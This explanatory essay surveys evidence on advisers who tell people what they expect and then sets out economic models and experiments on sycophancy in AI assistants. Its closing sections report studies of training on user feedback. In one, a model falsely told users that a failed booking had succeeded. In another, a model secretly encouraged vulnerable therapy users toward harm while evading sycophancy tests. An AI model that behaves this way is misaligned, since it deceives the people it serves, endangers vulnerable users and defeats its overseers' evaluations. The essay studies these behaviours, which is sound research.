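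The experiment is a fairly clean test of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of advisers who don't know their own ability. Nobody earned a commission, and the rules left no room for a sincere difference of opinion about the shell's colour. But nobody could be dismissed, and pay rose smoothly with reputation, as it does for Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) treats rewards for reputation and rewards that depend on a user's decision as different economic settings, and shows in a model that active selection by the user can undo the pull toward the user's prior. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people slant their findings to look competent than that they do so to avoid dismissal.

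### Presidents before an election

Elected leaders face dismissal on a known date. Canes-Wrone and Shotts, who had earlier published the pandering model with Herron, tested the idea on American presidents in *The Conditional Nature of Presidential Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (2004). They compared 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999 with surveys that regularly asked whether the public wanted more or less spending on particular issues.

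According to a Newswise summary of the findings, president and public agreed in 51 per cent of cases. When the next election was distant, approval ratings made no difference to a president's willingness to take the popular position. When it was close, higher approval went with taking the popular position more often among presidents below 50 per cent approval, but less often among those above 60 per cent. Presidents with average ratings followed opinion most, as the pandering model predicts for close contests.

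Honest agreement with the public would explain why a president takes popular positions, but it doesn't readily explain why the match between his proposals and public opinion should depend on his approval rating only when an election is near. This makes the result better evidence of fear of dismissal than a simple finding that presidents follow polls. But it rests on few cases, since only six presidents held office in those years and they fought at most six re-election campaigns. The 235 proposals also amount to far fewer independent observations, because all the proposals in one budget share an election date and much the same approval rating. Approval doesn't vary at random either, since a recession can both lower it and change what a government wants to spend.

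The differences between issues fit the theory less well. Agreement exceeded 90 per cent on health, crime and Social Security (the public pension system), but was only 32 per cent on defence and foreign aid. Shotts calls the first group "doorstep issues", because voters meet them in daily life. In the basic model, presidents should pander less where voters can more easily see whether a policy worked. Perhaps people know enough about doorstep issues that the popular policy is more often the right one, in which case presidents were agreeing honestly. Or perhaps voters care more about these issues and punish disagreement more harshly. Budget proposals can't show which explanation is right because they don't reveal what the president privately believed.

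### Advisers who also sell

Financial advisers depend on their clients' approval, but many also earn more from some products than from others. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained auditors posed as clients and brought different portfolios to their meetings with advisers. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that was profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others conflicted with advisers' interests because they consisted of very cheap index funds or included stock in the client's employer.

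The index-fund portfolio is the most useful comparison because it was already well diversified. An adviser who wanted to please the client, or simply to be right, could have praised it. Advisers instead pushed actively managed funds with higher fees. When agreeing with the client conflicted with earning more, income influenced advisers more. They did encourage clients who were chasing returns, but this was also profitable, so it is weak evidence that they wanted approval.

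The audits don't show that the advisers knew their advice was poor. Some may have believed that active funds were worth the fees. The advisers were also meeting prospective clients, so they were trying to win business and had no existing relationship to protect.

A study of life insurance in India does more to separate the effect of agreeing with customers from the effect of commissions. On commissions, *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013), which also used audits, found that agents overwhelmingly recommended products that paid them well but were strictly dominated, meaning that customers had a better alternative whatever their circumstances. The published version (Anagol et al., 2017) adds that agents seemed to aim for the largest premiums they could get, since commissions rise with premiums.

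But agents also went along with customers who were mistaken about what they needed. IFMR LEAD (2011), an Indian research centre, reports in a policy memo on the study that agents gave a customer's initial preference as much weight as the customer's actual needs, even when the more suitable product would have paid the agent a higher commission. An agent who cared only about the size of the commission would have corrected the customer in that case.

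Fear of losing the sale could explain this, since a customer who is told she is wrong may leave without buying, and a small commission is better than none. The situation is closer to Che and colleagues' model, in which the user can reject every option, than to the café owner's renewal decision. An agent who doesn't know which product is suitable might also reasonably defer to the customer. Either way, the direction of the advice varied with what the customer already believed, and a commission on one product alone wouldn't cause that.

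A rule change in India gives further evidence that agents consider how customers will react. From 1 July 2010, the country's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on equity-linked policies. Anagol and colleagues found that agents then recommended those policies much less often and turned to other products with high commissions and no disclosure requirement. Disclosure doesn't itself reduce a commission, so agents presumably expected customers to object once they knew about the commission.

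Competition may have helped more. The trade publication Cafemutual reports that agents gave better advice to customers who said they had already spoken to another agent. Its account of the study mentions sixty pilot audits. In the simple retention model, a closely matched rival increases the pressure to pander. Here, mentioning a rival may have warned agents that the customer could use what the rival had said to detect bad advice, as well as that the customer could go elsewhere.

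### What students reward

Students judge university teachers in a similar way, although teachers don't usually recommend one option over another. Many American universities use student ratings in decisions about promotion and tenure. Students give these ratings knowing how the course went, but not yet how well it prepared them for later courses.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared the two outcomes at the United States Air Force Academy, using data on 421 teachers and 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigned students to teachers at random within each required course, so good students couldn't seek out good teachers. Everyone taking introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam. One teacher marked the first question for every student, another the second, and so on, so teachers couldn't earn popularity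 by marking leniently. All students, including humanities majors, then had to take further courses that relied on calculus, several of them in engineering.

Carrell and West estimated each calculus teacher's *value added*, the difference the teacher made to students' marks, both in calculus and in later courses. A teacher one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised the corresponding marks by only about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. But teachers who ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other, with a correlation of −0.68 between the rankings.

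Teachers with higher ratings tended to add more value in calculus, where students could already see the gain, but less in later courses (correlations of 0.36 and −0.31). On the question about how effectively the teacher had helped students learn, each extra point was associated with value added that was 0.54 standard deviations higher in calculus and 0.45 lower in later courses. The other five questions that Carrell and West report showed the same pattern, though three of the six negative results were only marginally significant. The teacher whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings.

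Carrell and West conclude that teachers who raise current marks harm later achievement, but their data don't firmly support this. Their direct estimate of how the two kinds of value added vary together is negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The −0.68 figure comes from estimates for individual teachers that the statistical model had already adjusted toward the average. A safer conclusion is that teachers' good results in calculus did not predict good results later, and that students rewarded teachers for the calculus results.

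That finding is about users, and it supports the models' assumption that people reward outcomes they can see over ones they can't. It doesn't show that teachers changed how they taught to get better ratings. All the calculus teachers saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that some may have kept closely to what it covered while others taught the subject more broadly. They also consider explanations that give the teachers less credit for the later results, such as students working harder in subsequent courses to make up for a disappointing calculus grade.

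Experience is another possible cause. Teachers with more than three years' experience had value added 0.79 standard deviations lower in calculus and 0.66 higher in later courses. Junior teachers, with more to prove, may have concentrated on visible results, as Holmström's career-concerns model might suggest, or they may not yet have known how to teach for lasting understanding. The academy's most junior teachers were mostly captains and majors with master's degrees, whose careers presumably depended on much besides student ratings. Isolating the fear of being dropped would require comparing the same teachers when ratings counted toward their jobs and when they didn't.

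## Why might an AI company gain from an assistant that confirms what users expect?

An AI company can gain from an assistant that agrees with users because they enjoy agreement and rate agreeable answers highly. Cheng and Reshidi leave that motive out of their model, where a company loses users only by seeming less reliable than advertised. Even in this model, the company may do best with an assistant that confirms what a user expects, depending on how she checks the answers. If she checks every answer equally often, the company does better with an assistant that exaggerates.

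### Advertised and actual precision

An assistant's high score on graduate-level mathematics is weak evidence of how well it will forecast a café's takings. So when a café owner asks it for a forecast, the answer also gives her some evidence of how good the assistant is in her field.

Suppose she expects a new branch to take £100,000 a year, with a standard deviation of £20,000, and tells the assistant this when she asks. The assistant's honest best estimate is a weighted average of her expectation (the prior) and its own evidence. *Domain precision* is the weight this estimate puts on the evidence. *Advertised precision* is the weight the evidence would get if the assistant were as good in her field as the company advertises. The precision of the prior or the evidence is one divided by its variance. If the prior has precision 1 and the evidence has precision *τ*, the evidence gets a weight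 of *τ*/(1 + *τ*). Evidence as precise as the prior gets a weight of 0.5, and evidence four times as precise gets 0.8.

If the domain precision is 0.5 and the advertised precision is 0.8, evidence of £140,000 gives the same best estimates as in the earlier takings example, £120,000 for this assistant and £132,000 for one as good as advertised. Over many questions, the better assistant's answers would have a standard deviation of about £17,900 around users' expectations, compared with £14,100 for honest answers from the weaker one. Bold answers are therefore a sign of quality, as they were for Ottaviani and Sørensen's advisers who knew their own ability.

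The assistant is either as good as advertised or weaker, and its owner doesn't know which. If it is as good as advertised, it reports its best estimate. If it is weaker, the company decides during training how to turn its best estimate into an answer, and the owner knows this policy. An answer counts as sycophantic if it is closer to the owner's expectation than the assistant's best estimate is, and as exaggerated if it is further away.

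### What gives a weaker assistant away

The owner may check an answer, which in the model means learning the true figure. Each answer, with any check, changes the log odds she assigns to the assistant being as good as advertised. If it is not, those odds fall on average, and the company wants to keep the fall as small as possible. Cheng and Reshidi show that the average loss per answer has three parts:

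loss = KL + *D* × E[*a*] + E[*a* × (report − best estimate)²] / 2*v*

Here *a* is the probability that she checks a given answer, and E means the average over all answers.

Relative entropy (KL) measures how much the distribution of the weaker assistant's answers differs from that of an assistant as good as advertised. This term arises even if the user never checks anything. An honest weak assistant gives too many answers close to what users expect.

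*D* is the average amount by which a check counts against a weaker assistant when its answer is honest. The check counts against it because its answers tend to be further from the truth, even if it hasn't distorted anything. *D* = ½(*R* − 1 − ln *R*), where *R* is the variance remaining after the weaker assistant's answer divided by the variance remaining after the better one's. In the example, *R* is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so *D* is about 0.29 nats.

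The last part is the extra loss from distortion. Moving an answer away from the best estimate tends to move it further from the truth, which a check is likely to show. The loss is larger when *v*, the variance that remains after the better assistant's answer, is small, because an assistant that is nearly always right wouldn't miss by much.

### When users check every answer equally often

If the owner checks a fixed share *a* of answers, the company's best policy is to multiply every departure from her expectation by the same factor *k*. With domain precision *b* and advertised precision *B*, this factor solves

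1/*k* − (*b*/*B*)*k* = *ab*(*k* − 1)/(1 − *B*).

The left side is the benefit of stretching the answers a little more, because they then look more like the better assistant's. The right side is the cost of the distortion that checks reveal. With *b* = 0.5 and *B* = 0.8, the equation becomes

1/*k* − 0.625*k* = 2.5*a*(*k* − 1).

If she never checks, the right side is zero and *k* = √1.6 ≈ 1.26. If she checks half the answers, the equation becomes 1.875*k*² − 1.25*k* − 1 = 0, so *k* ≈ 1.14. If she checks all of them, it becomes 3.125*k*² − 2.5*k* − 1 = 0, so *k* ≈ 1.09.

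| Share of answers checked | Factor *k* | Report when the best estimate is £120,000 | Answers until she is 95% sure, honest policy | Answers until she is 95% sure, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | £125,300 | 62 | Never |
| Half | 1.14 | £122,700 | 15.2 | 17.5 |
| All | 1.09 | £121,900 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

The last two columns show how many unrelated questions the owner needs to ask, on average, to become 95 per cent sure that the assistant falls short, starting from even odds. Each figure is ln 19 divided by the average loss per answer. The company gains most from exaggeration when nobody checks, because the exaggerated answers then have exactly the same spread as the better assistant's and she never learns anything. When she checks everything, exaggeration delays her conclusion by less than half a question. Equal checking therefore exposes a weak assistant quickly, although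 it doesn't make the assistant honest.

Some exaggeration is always worthwhile here, because even a slight distortion brings a benefit, while the penalty grows with the square of the distortion and is negligible when the distortion is small. Cheng and Reshidi prove more generally that no pattern of checking makes honesty the best policy, because the risk of a check would have to cancel the benefit of imitation exactly at every possible answer. In the example, an assistant as good as advertised is 3.5 times as likely as an honest weaker one to answer about £140,000, and 23 times as likely to answer about £160,000. This ratio grows without limit, but an honest assistant loses only 0.29 nats on average from a check, so no check can cancel the benefit for answers far enough from the owner's expectation.

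### When users check surprising answers more often

Many people accept an answer that matches what they expected and check one that doesn't. This gives the company an extra reason to favor answers close to the user's expectation, because users are less likely to check them. If avoiding checks benefits the company more than looking bold does, the company's best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers.

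The gain is easiest to see when the company advertises almost perfect accuracy. Any error that a check reveals is then so damaging that the benefit of looking bold hardly matters, so the company chooses the answer that minimises the probability of a check multiplied by the expected squared error.

Suppose the owner expects £100,000 and checks 10 per cent of answers that match her expectation, and the probability of a check rises by one percentage point for every £1,000 between the answer and her expectation. The weaker assistant's best estimate is again £120,000, with a remaining variance of 200 (in thousands of pounds, squared). An honest answer has a 30 per cent chance of being checked, so the company's expected loss is 0.30 × 200 = 60. Saying £100,000 reduces that chance to 10 per cent but adds an error of 20, so the expected loss is 0.10 × (200 + 20²) = 60 again. The best answer for the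 company is about £115,800, which reduces the expected loss to 56. When the assistant's best estimate is within £17,500 of the owner's expectation, as about 78 per cent are, the company does best if the assistant repeats her figure.

When advertising is less extreme, the same policy can produce both sycophancy and exaggeration. In a numerical example from Cheng and Reshidi, domain precision is 0.3, advertised precision is 0.97, and the chance that the user checks an answer rises from zero for an expected answer to nearly 25 per cent for a surprising one. The best policy is sycophantic for about 85 per cent of the assistant's estimates and exaggerates the rest, those furthest from the user's expectation. If the user instead checked a quarter of all answers regardless of content, the assistant would exaggerate every time, by a factor of 1.19.

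The gap between advertising and performance in that example is very large, since a precision of 0.97 requires evidence about 75 times as precise as 0.3 does. With the café figures of 0.5 and 0.8, a check is much less damaging. Cheng and Reshidi give a condition that guarantees some sycophancy. To meet it, the owner would have to check nearly every answer that differed noticeably from her expectation, but fewer than about one in five of those that matched it. Milder habits might also produce sycophancy, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the theory makes sycophancy most likely where a company has greatly oversold its assistant.

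### Differences between topics

If advertised precision stays fixed, sycophancy fades both on topics where the assistant is nearly as precise as advertised and on topics where it knows almost nothing. When the assistant is nearly as precise as advertised, the incentive to look bold shrinks in proportion to the gap in precision, but the company's loss from a check shrinks in proportion to the gap squared, so the small distortion that remains is exaggeration. When the assistant knows almost nothing, honest answers would all lie close to the user's expectation and reveal how little it knows, so the company has to spread them out. The theory therefore predicts sycophancy mainly where the assistant knows something, but clearly less than advertised.

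When advertised precision is very high on two such topics, the assistant shades its answers more on the topic where its remaining uncertainty is larger relative to the usual spread of its answers. Cheng and Reshidi see these predictions as an advantage over explanations based on training rewards, which were not designed to explain why sycophancy varies by subject. They cite a benchmark in which AI models deferred to wrong answers from self-described experts more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This fits their theory, but a model that was simply less certain about the law would also defer more to such experts. Testing the theory properly would require measuring the assistant's accuracy on each topic separately from how users check its answers.

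### How far the assumptions hold

The result depends on Cheng and Reshidi's assumption that users check surprising answers more often. A user who only wants an accurate estimate has reason to check expected answers more often instead, because a surprising answer is more likely to come from a good assistant. In the café example, if the owner thinks the two kinds of assistant are equally likely, and both kinds report honestly, her typical error is about £12,100 after hearing "£100,000" and £10,300 after hearing "£140,000", so she would learn more by checking the expected answer.

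Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprises is rational only when the stakes rise fast enough with the degree of surprise to outweigh this effect. They do for a manager whose boss blames her only for departing from the usual course, and perhaps for anyone who would have to make an expensive change of plan because of a surprising answer. Other users may check surprises out of habit, but the company has the same incentive either way.

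When only two answers are possible, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of newspapers, the wish to look reliable leads to conformity even without selective checking. Many questions people ask AI assistants fall between having two possible answers and having a continuous range of them. "Does intermittent fasting work?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, but the answer can express any degree of confidence.

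Knowing the policy also protects users to some extent. If a user assumed that every assistant reported its honest best estimate, the user would treat bolder unchecked answers as stronger evidence of quality, which would give the company a reason to exaggerate without limit. Few users know how a company has trained its assistant, though they may get a rough sense of it over many questions. To set this policy, the company needs to know how well its assistant performs in each field, unless it arrives at a similar policy by selecting among versions of the assistant.

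The incentive Cheng and Reshidi describe also depends on users leaving when they lose confidence in the assistant, and not all of them do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who noticed flattery stopped conversing with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks. One wrote that loneliness leads people to accept flattery. A user who stays for companionship is not judging the assistant by its precision, so the incentive would have little effect on how the company treats her.

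They conclude that the incentive they describe would remain even if training no longer rewarded agreement. This follows from their model, but they don't estimate how much of the sycophancy in actual assistants comes from avoiding checks and how much from rewards for agreement.

### When the user's satisfaction counts

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) start by assuming that an AI is rewarded directly for pleasing the user. The AI has more information than the user about some fact that affects her, and its objective gives weight both to accuracy and to how well off she believes she is. It therefore has an incentive to tilt its advice toward what she would like to believe, which may differ from what she expects. For example, a voter may hope that a tariff will create jobs but doubt that it will.

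Sophisticated users anticipate the tilt and can subtract the part of the message that depends predictably on their politics, so it doesn't mislead them on average. But the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts, and users can't recover the missing information by correcting for the tilt.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose two voters are equally uncertain about the tariff's effect, with a variance of 1, and each misreads an AI's message somewhat, with an error variance of 1. If the message moves one for one with the facts, reading it removes half of a voter's uncertainty. If it moves only half as much, it removes a fifth. Now add a tilt to the one-for-one message of +1 for the voter who hopes the tariff works and −1 for the one who hopes it fails. If both know about the tilt, they subtract it, and it doesn't change their average beliefs. If both take the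 message at face value, each moves toward her own hopes by half the tilt, and they end up a full standard deviation apart, though they began in agreement.

The misunderstanding matters to the calculation because voters who could read the message perfectly could scale a muted answer back up. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the owner doesn't know which assistant she has. If she knew it was the weaker one, she could divide the gap between its £125,300 forecast and what she expected by 1.26 to recover the honest £120,000. In Egorov and Sonin's model, even a user who fully understands the AI's objective learns less than she would from an honest adviser.

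Naive users underestimate the incentive to accommodate their political views, so they mistake accommodation for information. Egorov and Sonin find that these users' preferences then distort their factual beliefs, which leads to polarization and radicalization. Using a simple model in an appendix to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann likewise find that sophisticated users discount sycophancy correctly on average, while naive users' choices converge less.

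Greater sophistication helps a user interpret the AI's message but can make the message itself worse, presumably because the AI has to tilt it further to please a user it expects to discount encouragement. Ottaviani and Sørensen's advisers responded similarly to readers who adjusted for the tilt in their advice. Better-informed users, by contrast, receive more informative and less tilted advice.

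In Egorov and Sonin's model, the distortion matters most for people whose hopes and beliefs diverge, such as a voter who wants a tariff to work but doubts that it will. It matters least for people who already believe what they would like to be true, the group usually thought to be most at risk in an echo chamber.

This distinction suggests a way to test an AI. Researchers can't change whether a tariff creates jobs, but they can vary what a simulated user hopes independently of what she expects. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can then infer from the AI's replies how responsive it is to the facts. The same experiment might help distinguish their explanation from Cheng and Reshidi's, in which answers move toward what the user expects even if she would rather hear something else.

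The model is based on the assumptions that welcome beliefs make users feel better off and that the AI's objective rewards this. Ratings during training could provide such a reward, but the evidence on what users prefer is mixed. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did not prefer greater sycophancy. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people reading advice on dilemmas favoured an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from their own. An AI that maximised their satisfaction might therefore contradict them quite often, as long as it reasoned from their values. But the dilemmas involved values, and people may be less willing to be contradicted about political facts.

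### A long conversation with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a conversation in which the user's replies shape the next answer, which neither of the previous models does. The researchers wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe.

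In one of their illustrations, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe. Suppose that they are, and that she starts out 50 per cent sure of it. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in line with her current belief, so if she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth, and tells her about one. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the process repeats for 100 rounds.

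An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it is false. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, simulated 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. (They cite a benchmark that found rates of sycophancy between 50 and 70 per cent in leading models, as a rough guide to realistic levels.)

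At first the user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. If it is, she almost never becomes convinced of something false. If every reply is sycophantic, she does so half the time, because the replies then carry no information about vaccines and what she ends up believing depends on her early opinions. Even a 10 per cent share of sycophantic replies raises the rate significantly. A chatbot that invents claims at random also misleads her, but less often at every level, because its errors aren't based on what she has said. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) identifies her mistake as circular reasoning, because she treats examples that the chatbot chose to fit her hypothesis as independent evidence for it.

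Barring a sycophantic chatbot from making false statements helps, but it can still push a user further toward a false belief by repeatedly choosing true facts that support it. Suppose a user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot has two independent pieces of evidence, each with a 40 per cent chance of suggesting danger. At least one will suggest danger 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of the time, and the chatbot can report that one.

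The size of the effect follows from the simulation's parameters. Each reply multiplies the odds of the false answer by either 3/2 or 2/3, so the user needs twelve more replies for it than against it to be 99 per cent sure it is true. This table gives the probability that she ever becomes that sure if the conversation has no time limit. Stopping after 100 rounds can only lower these probabilities.

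| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot must report true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

The "ideal Bayesian" used to produce these figures reasons perfectly but starts from a false assumption about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also simulate an informed user, who knows how sycophantic replies work but not how common they are. She starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, then updates her estimate based on how closely the replies follow her stated opinions.

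An informed user's rate of false conviction is much lower than an uninformed user's at every level of sycophancy. If the chatbot may invent evidence, her rate is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 per cent of replies are sycophantic. The rate falls once that share reaches 60 per cent, because such frequent agreement is easy to notice. If the chatbot must report true evidence, the rate rises with sycophancy and is significantly higher from 20 per cent upward. The truthful chatbot misleads informed users more often than the one that invents evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective facts leave fewer statistical traces for the user to detect.

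However, Bayes' rule keeps these effects small. When a user whose assumptions are correct becomes 99 per cent sure of an answer, she is right at least 99 per cent of the time. If she starts from even odds, she can therefore become that sure of the false answer in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users. But the title's claim about ideal Bayesians covers both a large risk for users who misunderstand the chatbot and a small one for users who understand it.

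An awareness campaign would probably help real people less than it helps the simulated user, because she learns exactly how the chatbot selects its replies, while a warning might tell people only that the chatbot tends to agree with them. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, yet they continued to spiral.

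In other respects the simulation may overstate the danger. The user discusses a single question for 100 rounds without consulting anyone else, and she knows how strong each piece of evidence is supposed to be. Evidence from an occasional independent source wouldn't depend on her stated opinion, so it would weaken the feedback. The simulation covers only belief, but people in these cases have often also withdrawn from friends and family.

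The simulated user can't leave, so the results don't directly show what a company would gain. But Cheng and Reshidi assume that users abandon an assistant they find unreliable. Together, the results and this assumption suggest that a company with informed users would have reason to stop its assistant from inventing evidence, because invented evidence makes sycophancy easier to spot. The assistant could then keep agreeing with users by choosing which true facts to mention.

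## How does user approval enter an AI assistant's behaviour?

A company may have reasons to want an agreeable assistant, but an assistant can also become agreeable without anyone intending it. Users' approval can affect which answers are rewarded in training, which version a company releases and which products stay on the market.

### Ratings as a reward

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people also compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which one people will prefer. The assistant then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

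Developers often combine several rewards. Suppose the café owner asks where to open her second branch, and the evidence favours the station. An answer that recommends the station scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. One that endorses her preference for the high street scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has the rest, the total rewards are

station: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

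high street: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.6 + 0.2*w*.

The high street scores higher overall once *w* is above 0.5. In general, the threshold is the gap in accuracy divided by the sum of the gaps in accuracy and approval, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3). If the accuracy scores differed by only 0.1, a weight above 0.25 would be enough. Approval therefore has the most influence on questions where good and bad answers get similar accuracy scores.

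A higher reward makes an answer more likely, but not certain. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual form of RLHF, which raises the reward while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* to the power *β* × reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A larger *β* means that training favours higher-reward answers more strongly. With *w* at 0.6, endorsing the high street earns a reward of 0.72, against 0.66 for the other answer. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model will endorse the high street 65 per cent of the time when *β* is 10, and 95 per cent when *β* is 50.

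The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed with users beforehand. If training doubles the odds of agreement, a model that agreed 50 per cent of the time will agree 67 per cent of the time, but one that agreed 1 per cent of the time will agree only 2 per cent of the time. A model that already answers a question firmly, whatever the user thinks, is therefore hard to shift towards agreement.

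### What raters prefer

Whether RLHF makes an assistant more agreeable depends on what people reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence from five assistants, which newer ones have long since replaced. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

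To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. They used GPT-4 to label the pairs on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

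The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that confirmed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, although on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower almost half the time.

Optimising answers for this reward model made assistants repeat users' mistakes less often when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, but more often as reinforcement learning went on. The assistant was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings are unlikely to be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 versions of open models from five families. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version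 with later training did so. Later training included fine-tuning on examples as well as on preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

Shapira and colleagues can explain why optimisation sometimes increases agreement and sometimes reduces it. They took questions in which the user expressed a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

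They also show that agreement can win most comparisons and still earn the lower average reward. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to nine in ten corrections, by 60 per cent to 40 each time, but prefer the tenth correction, an exceptionally good one, 99 per cent of the time. Agreement wins about 54 per cent of comparisons overall. The usual reward model, however, works in log odds, and the average for agreement is

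0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.365 − 0.460 = −0.095.

Light training would therefore reduce agreement. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so in other cases a few very persuasive answers that agree with the user could increase agreement.

Raters' preference for agreement may also be weaker than people often assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three sets of human comparisons to measure how much more often people preferred the more validating of two answers than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. Many of the validating answers were appropriate because the user was right. But when users made false claims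 about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How developers collect ratings, and from whom, may therefore matter more than any general human liking for flattery.

Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be worst when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a mistaken belief will take agreement for accuracy. Users rate answers to their own questions whenever they click a thumbs-up button.

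### Training on users' own reactions

Meta has tested this kind of feedback on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, but users whose share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

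The researchers then trained three versions of a model and gave them to randomly chosen users. All three versions used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
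| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows a side effect. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye each time. Training on a sign of approval can therefore work against retention, even though the two normally go together.

The main change was a more cheerful tone. The experiment didn't measure whether the model agreed with more false beliefs, but the reward model offered little protection against this because it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) points out that positive feedback from users can directly amplify sycophancy.

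In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more harmful possibilities with simulated users. In one setting, a simple case of partial verification, a user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. After training on these ratings, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

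In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Only 2 per cent of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from the information it had about them and encouraged them, but gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy detected no change in this model, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble those users' messages.

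Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent such behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant then discouraged more users from booking at all, which is harder to detect than a false claim.

Williams and colleagues used other language models to play the users in these experiments and designed the settings so that harmful answers would earn good ratings. The results therefore show what behaviour training can produce when harmful answers are rewarded, but not how often real users reward such answers.

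### Agreement without user ratings

Developers can replace human raters with an AI judge that scores answers against written criteria, but the criteria may also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

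They then trained a small model with criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 such values. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test answers when the criteria emphasised a value, and in 36.9 per cent when they suppressed it. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that approval can enter through a developer's description of a good answer, but the effect was small even under favourable conditions.

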